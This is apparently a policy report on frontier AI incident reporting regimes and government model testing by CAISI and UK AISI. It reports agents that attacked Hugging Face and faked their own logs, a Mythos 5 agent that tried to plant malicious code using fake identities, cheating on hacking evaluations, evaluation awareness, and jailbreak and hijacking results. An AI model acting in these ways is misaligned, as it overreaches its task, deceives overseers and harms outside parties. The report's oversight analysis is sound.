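| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

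After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This resembles the two-stage reporting that Arnold and Llerena recommended.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. California, OpenAI's home state, did not require the company to report it. OpenAI may have been required to report under European law, or it may simply have thought it wise. The Act defines a serious incident by harm such as death or serious property damage, and the cybersecurity category comes from the voluntary code. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran mainly on a research model that was never for sale, although KQED reported that they also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the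 company had released. The AI Office has published no count of the reports it receives, so outsiders cannot check whether less forthcoming companies report their incidents.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United heard about it through an internal program and warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never got the warning.

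The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA handed the program to NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone. The FAA still pays for the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but doesn't see who wrote the reports.

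Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send NASA descriptions of what went wrong. At least two analysts, mostly people with long careers in aviation, read each report, usually within three working days. They can call the reporter with questions. Then they remove the identifying details and return the date-stamped part of the form that has the reporter's name on it. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it. NASA publishes most of what it learns in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

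The stamped slip is what makes reporting attractive. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the license, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
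- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days.

FAA rules also forbid the agency from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA forwards those reports with names attached, and independent investigators take over the accident cases.

The immunity is narrower than the protection in the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would bar governments from using anything a company shares to regulate it. The FAA may write a new rule because of what pilots tell NASA, and it can punish a pilot if it learns of a violation some other way and the conditions for immunity aren't met. The immunity covers penalties for honest mistakes, and that has been enough to bring in about 100,000 reports a year and more than two million since the system started. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

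The aviation safety reports NASA collects are a biased sample of what goes wrong in the air. Pilots have the most reason to file when they think they may have broken a rule, so the reports probably overrepresent deviations from an assigned altitude and underrepresent problems such as badly designed checklists. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. Researchers can use the reports to learn how a problem happens, and flight records and traffic counts to estimate how often it happens.

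### Two million device reports a year

Since 1984, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required medical device manufacturers to report problems. A manufacturer usually has 30 days to report after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the malfunction would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. A similar rule for AI would cover many of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out.

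Two years after the rule took effect, Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The agency was less likely to hear about more serious problems. Hospitals had no duty to report at the time, and manufacturers couldn't report problems that hospitals didn't tell them about. A follow-up in 1989 found that serious shortcomings remained. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths and serious injuries too.

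That law didn't solve the problem. In 1991, the FDA cleared the first power morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts tissue into small pieces. In some patients, the tool spread an undetected cancer through the abdomen. The Government Accountability Office, as the audit office is now called, found in 2017 that the FDA received no report of this until December 2013. Doctors may have blamed the cancer rather than the device. Such problems can go unreported without anyone hiding them, because people report what they recognize as a device problem.

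Medical device manufacturers also miss their reporting deadlines. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71 percent arrived within 30 days, and about 9 percent took more than six months. A few manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports, so a regulator could have reduced late reporting considerably by pursuing those companies.

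The FDA now gets more than two million medical device reports a year, about 5,500 a day, which is too many for people to study each one closely. In 2009, the health department's inspector general found that even when the volume was less than a tenth of that, FDA analysts did not consistently read reports on time and the agency rarely acted when companies reported late.

Reports about surgical staplers led the FDA to regulate them more strictly, but only after the agency had held many of the reports for years. The FDA had allowed some manufacturers to file summaries of familiar problems in a database that the public couldn't see. In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported nearly 10,000 stapler malfunctions to that database in 2016, while the public database showed 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions. That month the FDA announced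 that it had received more than 41,000 individual stapler reports since 2011, including 366 deaths. It ended the summary program, and in 2021 it moved staplers for internal use to a stricter category, which required manufacturers to submit performance tests and clearer labels before selling new ones. Surgeons and outside researchers might have warned about the staplers sooner if they had been able to read the hidden reports.

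### A cyber reporting law without a rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require companies that run critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and power grids, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. No company has yet had to file a report under the law, because the requirement begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

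The statute gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley). CISA published its proposal slightly late, in April 2024, and missed the final deadline in October 2025. By then it had moved its target to May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). In July 2026 it was aiming for September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that only federal civilian agencies had to tell CISA about incidents.

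Much of the delay came from a dispute over scope. CISA's proposal covered about 316,000 organizations, and companies objected that its definition of an incident would, in the words of the Wiley alert, "flood CISA with low-impact reporting". Companies also answered to other agencies. In 2023, a federal council counted 52 existing or proposed cyber reporting requirements, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has since said officials gave "a lot of attention" to fitting the new rule with these requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

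A funding lapse at CISA's parent department caused some of the delay too, forcing the agency to postpone public meetings on the rule planned for March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) correctly predicted that this would push back the rule. In September, the agency was finalizing the regulation while preparing to fill hundreds of critical jobs, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

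In 2024, CISA estimated that its reporting system would receive about 210,000 reports over eleven years and cost the federal government about $1.2 billion, or about $5,700 per report. A frontier AI program would receive far fewer reports, but each would probably take longer to understand.

The FRONTIER Act defines its main terms in the bill itself, so its reporting duty would not have to wait, as CIRCIA's has, for a full rule on who must report what. Given CISA's record, the bill's 180-day deadline for opening the incident channel still looks optimistic. A long delay would also do more damage than CIRCIA's has, because the bill would bar states from requiring incident reports in the meantime.

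CIRCIA's protections for companies are worth copying. Agencies can't regulate a company using information they got solely from its report, and plaintiffs can't use the report as evidence in court. If a company fails to report, CISA can request the information and then subpoena it, and can share what it obtains by subpoena with regulators or prosecutors. Companies are therefore better off reporting than waiting for the government to find out, which is a more reliable incentive than a promise of confidentiality alone.

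### What made the reports useful?

| System | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Volume | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | NASA | About 100,000 a year | Anonymity; no penalty for most honest mistakes |
| Medical device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | FDA | More than 2 million a year | A report is not an admission of fault |
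| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies | CISA | None required yet | Agencies can't regulate using the report alone |
| Executive Order 14110 | AI developers and cluster owners | Commerce Department | Not public | Confidential |
| SB 53 | AI developers and the public | Cal OES | Not public | Closed to records requests |

The number of reports a system receives is a poor measure of its success. The FDA receives about twenty times as many reports as NASA and has missed problems for years, while NASA has people who read each report as it arrives. A report's usefulness depends heavily on whether someone who knows the subject reads it soon enough to call the person who wrote it. To review AI reports this way, the Commerce Department would need people who have worked with AI agents, just as NASA has analysts who have flown planes.

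Shared definitions let those readers connect cases. If one laboratory reports a "sandbox escape" and another reports "unexpected network access", an analyst may not notice that both agents exploited the same service for downloading software. The questions on CISA's new form, which Mascellino described, use the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. CISA hopes this will help it recognize a single campaign in what would otherwise look like separate incidents. AI developers have no equally settled vocabulary for what goes wrong with agents, although NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of a control incident is a start.

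A reporting system has to protect people from the consequences they fear. A pilot mainly fears penalties from the FAA, so the FAA's waiver works. An engineer at an AI company has no federal license to lose and mainly fears being fired, which a federal waiver of penalties would not prevent. State law is ahead of the FRONTIER Act in protecting these employees. SB 53 and the Illinois law both require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted.

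Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of use. The FDA cautions that its reports can't show how often a device fails, partly because it doesn't know how often people use the device. Airlines and the FAA record flights and flying hours, so aviation officials can tell whether accidents are becoming rarer even as traffic grows. The nearest AI equivalent might be hours of agent activity. AI companies almost certainly have these totals in their billing or computing records. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require companies to report them, though doing so would add only one line to a quarterly summary.

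Somebody must also be able to act on the pattern, which doesn't always require a new AI law. Bommasani and colleagues argue that adverse event reports can reveal risks that existing agencies already have the authority to address, and can show where they lack it. The FDA could reclassify staplers because it already regulated them. If reports showed that AI agents were repeatedly attacking hospitals, health officials and CISA would have some powers to help the hospitals, but neither could set containment standards for the laboratory that ran the agents.

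### Where the comparison with AI fails

NASA's reporting system can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others, but there are so few leading AI companies that readers could often tell which one an anonymized report concerned. An AI version of the system could still withhold an employee's name from the public, but if only six people had seen the incident, their manager might guess who wrote the report.

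The FDA also receives reports from both hospitals and manufacturers. Hospitals see problems that manufacturers would prefer to play down, and manufacturers get complaints from many hospitals. When only the developer uses a model, no separate customer can report problems. Hugging Face could provide a second account because the agents attacked it, but if an agent disables monitoring inside its developer's laboratory, nobody outside would see it. Random inspections or continuing access for outside evaluators are therefore more important for such models than for medical devices.

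An AI model may be out of date before a pattern appears in reports about it. The FDA's analysis of staplers covered more than seven years, during which the basic product changed slowly. A frontier developer may replace its leading model within months, and the new one may be better at hacking or at noticing when it is being tested. Rates from the old model are then weak evidence about the new one. Reports can still be useful for identifying problems that carry over between models, such as a flaw in the test environment or a training method that rewards cheating.

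Aviation and medicine were also able to learn from many separate accidents. A crash ends, and investigators can study the wreckage while other planes keep flying. Some of the AI risks that worry researchers, such as a stolen model that its makers can't recall or an agent that copies itself to outside computers, might not end with the first incident. People who doubt those risks can reasonably answer that reporting has worked well for ordinary failures and that most AI failures will be ordinary, but both views support collecting reports of near misses.

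Finally, a developer may know less about what its AI agents did than a pilot knows about what happened in the cockpit, and the agents, unlike a stapler, can tamper with the evidence. According to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer could therefore file an honest report on time and still be wrong. A useful AI incident report would have to explain how the company knows what its agents did and rely, where possible, on records the agents couldn't change.

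## What can a government evaluator learn by testing a model?

Officials who test a model themselves may find things that its developer missed or did not report. But a test covers one version of a model, on a limited set of tasks, for a limited time. The conclusions officials can draw from it depend heavily on choices the testers make before they start.

### From the access agreement to the report

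Testers first need terms of access. CAISI and UK AISI get unreleased models through voluntary agreements, so the developer has a say in which version they see, for how long and with how much background information. METR's (2026) private evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrates such terms. METR queried the model, gave Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. Its observations date from September 23, and it published them on November 9, after Anthropic had a chance to edit the text. By then METR had finished a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its fuller view.

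Which version an evaluator tests matters because developers often keep improving a model after testers receive it. UK AISI tested more than one checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A newer checkpoint solved a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimate of what the best models can do.

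Testers have more control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it ran the weights on its own cloud servers. It also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests to check that it had set the model up correctly, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

The testers then choose a threat and turn it into tasks they can score. Hacking is relatively easy to score because a program can check whether the model broke in. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model a faulty version of the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the fault. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 faults and records how far the model gets with each, from crashing the engine to making it run any code.

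Chemistry and biology tests need more expert judgment, because someone has to decide whether an answer would help a person in a laboratory. CAISI has looked outside government for some of this work. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, made a chemistry-risk test called DualChem through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

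The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to do as well as it can. Small choices can affect the score, as when CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its math tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The computing budget also matters, because an agent can keep trying until the testers stop it. UK AISI found that raising the cap on computation changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Evaluators therefore need to report the computing budget with each score.

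A score of 32 percent on ExploitBench also means little until someone compares it with something. One comparison is with people. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Comparisons with earlier models are cheaper, and CAISI makes them with item response theory, a method from the statistics of exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

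p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates models' abilities from many models' results on many tasks, and scales its charts so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it about 91 percent of the time.

A single overall score can hide what a model is especially good at. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, but GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles. An official worried about one kind of attack should look at the scores on each test separately.

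If the developer reviews the draft, its engineers may spot a faulty test setup or a detail that would help attackers. They may also press for gentler wording, so the agency should make the final decision about its conclusions. When CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 differed from Z.ai's claims, CAISI published both in its report. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself.

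### Capability, safeguards and behavior

Capability tests measure the most a model can do. Safeguard tests measure how well the version released to customers resists misuse. Behavior tests examine what a model does without being asked.

A good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Testers usually turn off a company's outer filters to measure capability and turn them back on to measure safeguards. A model may therefore be very good at hacking but hard for a criminal to use, at least until someone steals the weights or finds a way around the filters.

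Safeguard results also depend on how testers frame their requests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals). CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without overtly malicious framing, and it refused none of them.

Even good refusals give an open-weight model limited protection, because anyone who runs it can alter it. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tested this filtering on open-weight protein models and found it effective, but someone might be able to restore the capability with further training.

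For models that stay on a company's servers, safeguards have improved. UK AISI's staff look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways to get around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and several hours of expert work would deter a casual user more than a well-funded group.

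A test can reveal behavior that the evaluator was not testing for. In 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and let it use the internet, as a real attacker could. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

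The testers set out to measure hacking skill and learned something arguably more important about how the model pursues a goal. They learned this from records of what the agents did, whereas a pass rate alone would have shown only whether the model got the data.

The rate of 9 in 43 comes from one model in one setting, with the safeguards off and a task that invited hacking, so it can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this in an office. Behavior rates are more useful for comparing models in the same setting. In simulations Anthropic ran later, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, which is still high but much lower than the roughly 80 percent for an earlier model.

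### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first big public comparison came out in the fall of 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The widest gaps were in software engineering and hacking.

The most quoted result concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent work for them. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. This ratio is alarming, but a user would also need the underlying rates, because a 12-fold difference could mean 6 percent against 0.5 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent, which call for quite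 different precautions.

Some other findings concerned trade more than danger. CAISI calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. It also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives.

The GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 is a better model for what a government evaluator could publish about any company. It separates capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, and gives error estimates and computing budgets. Some of its capability scores, in percent, show why the choice of test matters:

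| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software problems) | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| PortBench (CAISI's private software test) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (high school mathematics) | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99.5 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on CAISI's private test. GLM-5.2's training data may have included some of the public problems or their solutions, or the private test may simply be harder, which leaves more room for good models to pull ahead. In either case, an official with only the public score would have greatly underestimated the gap between the two models. The mathematics test could no longer distinguish the models because they all got nearly everything right.

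None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but attacks tailored by CAISI's software worked sooner against it than against the American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so people who use the model through Z.ai's service may get different results, especially on safeguards.

Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026) that UK AISI ran 70 narrow hacking tests of its own and, like CAISI, found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Because both teams found this result, it is unlikely to come from a fault in one team's setup.

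When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together later that month, they could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model. The estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, so NIST gave a wider margin of error for Kimi K3 than for other models. The institutes published their results a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to come out.

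Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 faults, whereas the best models reached it on 20 on average. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, it got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The average suggests that Kimi K3 is well behind the leaders. The one success probably matters more to a defender, since it shows that the model can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in.

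### UK AISI's hardest hacking test

By December 2026, The Last Ones had become too easy for the best models. UK AISI built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models, all with their hacking safeguards turned off.

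GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute's control, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the test. A setup error gave the model a head start, and the network had no security team to notice the attack and respond. If the control model had the same head start, the error can't explain the whole difference between the models. The lack of defenders is harder to discount, because the test doesn't measure whether a real company would have noticed an intruder within five hours.

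The result still gives officials evidence that a company's own announcement might not, because a government body chose the task, compared the model with an older one on the same network, and published its method. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on defending themselves, responded by telling them to reassess their resilience now.

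### What does a government add?

UK AISI built Zero Energy in consultation with the NCSC, whose staff know how real attackers work. Government scientists who study chemical and biological weapons may similarly know which step usually stops amateurs from making one, and can test whether a model helps with that step. A company or university would have to rely on published proxies, and might measure help with a step that doesn't stop amateurs.

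This knowledge would help in CAISI's biology tests. For GLM-5.2, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer therefore counts against the model, even though it might set a would-be attacker back. Checking accuracy requires people who know the right answers, and much of what they know can't be published. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes defense science agencies as working closely with UK AISI, so the institute at least has such people to ask.

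A government tester also doesn't profit from a model's sales. A developer that finds a problem a week before launch has to weigh it against the cost of a delay, and an evaluator hired by the developer may worry about losing its next contract.

But a government evaluator may have a stake in the results. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but the Commerce Department promotes American technology and had a reason to like them. The best protection against bias is a published method. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat many of the tests. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased American model, so readers would have to trust the tester more.

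### How much do 50 failures prove?

Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 50 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, they set this chance equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

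The model could therefore succeed almost 6 percent of the time without the testers having been especially unlucky. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same figure.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, testers can rule out success rates above about 1 percent. Whether this is good enough depends on what happens when the model succeeds and how often people can try. At a 1 percent rate, someone who can make 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The same rate is much less useful to an attacker who would be exposed by a single failure.

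Evaluators can sometimes afford the computing for larger samples. At $50 a run, 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost $15,000, though failed runs might last longer and cost more. Experiments with people are harder to enlarge, since 300 attempts might mean recruiting and supervising 300 volunteers.

Successes in small samples also leave the true success rate uncertain. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to a later UK AISI post, but that difference is too small to show an improvement. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy show only that its true rate on that network is probably above 78 percent.

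These calculations account only for chance. If testers gave the model a poor prompt or too small a budget, all 300 trials repeat that mistake. Error bars have the same limit. CAISI's report of July 8 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint report on Kimi K3, about two weeks later, gave the same model 24 percent on the same test and did not explain the difference. The gap is small but nearly three times the standard error, so a change in setup may have mattered more than chance.

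Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds an answer key has shown some skill, but possibly not the one the testers wanted to measure. Testers need to read the records of successful runs before counting those runs as successes, which takes far longer than adding up a score.

### When a model suspects a test

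More trials won't help if the model acts differently because it suspects a test. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on it by looking at their internal activity. In 43 percent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, a signal that the model was treating the situation as a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave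 little or no estimate of how much these choices changed, or in which direction.

The objection is a good one. A model that suspects a test may behave better in order to pass, or it may behave worse if it concludes that the people in the scenario are fictional and can't be hurt. An official who knows only the 43 percent figure can't tell whether to treat the audit as too optimistic or too pessimistic.

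Testers also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations was "not always verbalized". Test awareness has also risen in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, as Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

Test awareness weakens reassuring results the most, such as a capability test that the model fails or a behavior test that it passes. Those are the results a company would most like to cite before a release. If a model breaks into a network in 12 of 12 attempts, it hardly matters whether it suspected a test. A separate filter that blocks hacking requests should also work the same way whatever the model suspects.

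### What deeper access could repair

Short testing windows, such as the 30-day limit in the June executive order, make all of these problems worse. Earlier access would help, especially if a developer let the government prepare its tests on a version still in training and then repeat the most important ones on the final version. The developer would also need to tell the agency about any large changes it made later.

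Evaluators may get no access to a model at all. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, eWeek reported, though the institute did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Evaluators' own safety problems can also interrupt testing. After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now limits internet access more tightly and monitors runs as they happen. These precautions are sensible, but they may make some tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet freely.

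Access to a model's internal activity would probably be the most useful addition for studying test awareness. Testers who can only send queries see only what the model writes. With the developer's tools, they could also check whether the model was treating a scenario as a test, and compare its choices when that signal was strong and when it was weak. The comparison would be imperfect, because the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways, and the tools for reading internal activity are unreliable. But it would begin to answer cheema's question about direction. Separately, information about the training data would show whether the model had already seen the test questions.

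An agency could also test the systems meant to catch a misbehaving model. UK AISI's staff have started doing this with AI companies' internal monitors. These tests are valuable because they check whether a company would notice misbehavior, which doesn't require proving that the model is well behaved.

After release, records of real use can show behavior that tests missed. If agents delete files or attack outside systems more often when customers use them than they did in the laboratory, the laboratory test was probably misleading. A company could give an agency regular counts of such events, along with total hours of use and a sample of records with users' details removed. Privacy would limit how much the agency could read. If only employees use a model, the records would have to come from inside the company, and they may contain fewer customer secrets but more trade secrets.

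None of those records exist for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. The agency can instead keep a copy and test it again whenever better prompts, better tools or larger computing budgets become available. These may let people do more with the same weights, so a test in July could understate what people can do by December with a model that nobody can recall.

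## How many people and how much money would the work take?

CAISI does its testing with about 30 people, and the center's funding is less than $15 million a year, according to Hadas Gold's August 2026 CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. NIST puts the center's 2026 funding at $11.0 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

Most of that money depends on one sentence in the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law. In that sentence, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of it through CAISI. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI much less and still followed the instruction.

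For 2027 the administration asked for $28.0 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would raise the number of positions in its whole AI program from 93 to 127. The program's budget would grow by $17 million, the same amount as CAISI's, so most of the 34 new positions would probably be at CAISI, giving it a staff of around 64. NIST expects only 25 full-time years of work from the new positions in the first year, presumably because it can't fill them all immediately.

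The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 percent. Funding for biotechnology, on which CAISI needs advice, would fall by about a third.

Congress hasn't agreed on any of this. The House's proposed total for the laboratories is close to the request, but Gates and Szakal don't show how much of it would go to CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) didn't release five of its 2027 funding bills until November 12. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as unsettled, with a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. Under a stopgap, agencies normally spend at the previous year's rate, so CAISI can't base its hiring on a $28 million request.

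### Three times the staff in London

UK AISI has about three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Gold, and about eight times the budget, at roughly £66 million a year. That is more than twice as much money per employee. Some of the budget goes to outside researchers as grants, and some pays for test networks and computing.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | About 90 |
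| Yearly budget | $11 million | About £66 million |
| Usual top pay for technical staff | A little under $200,000 | About £145,000 ($190,000) |
| Computing | Rented cloud servers, among other sources | Priority access to public supercomputers |

The British pay figure comes from 2025 job advertisements, which offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. The American figure is the usual ceiling on federal salaries. The top of the British range is close to that ceiling, so UK AISI built a much larger staff without paying more than the federal government ordinarily can. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because AI companies pay less in London than in San Francisco, but it suggests that pay isn't CAISI's only problem. UK AISI has also had steadier political support, and nobody has threatened to fire most of its staff.

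The supercomputers include Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. NIST's budget update gives no separate figure for CAISI's computing. CAISI could afford ordinary tests on a bigger budget. Giving 20 models ten tests each, with 300 runs per test at Zero Energy's $50 a run, would cost $3 million. That is more than a quarter of CAISI's present budget but 3 percent of a $100 million budget.

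### What the bills would pay for

Representative Obernolte is the lead sponsor of the three House proposals below, and they treat money very differently.

| Proposal | Authorized spending | Specially paid experts | Fees from companies | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | No limit on number | Could cover all of CAISI's costs under the draft | 3 years after enactment |
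| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | 15 | None | 5 years after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No amount | No provision | Cover registration only | No date |

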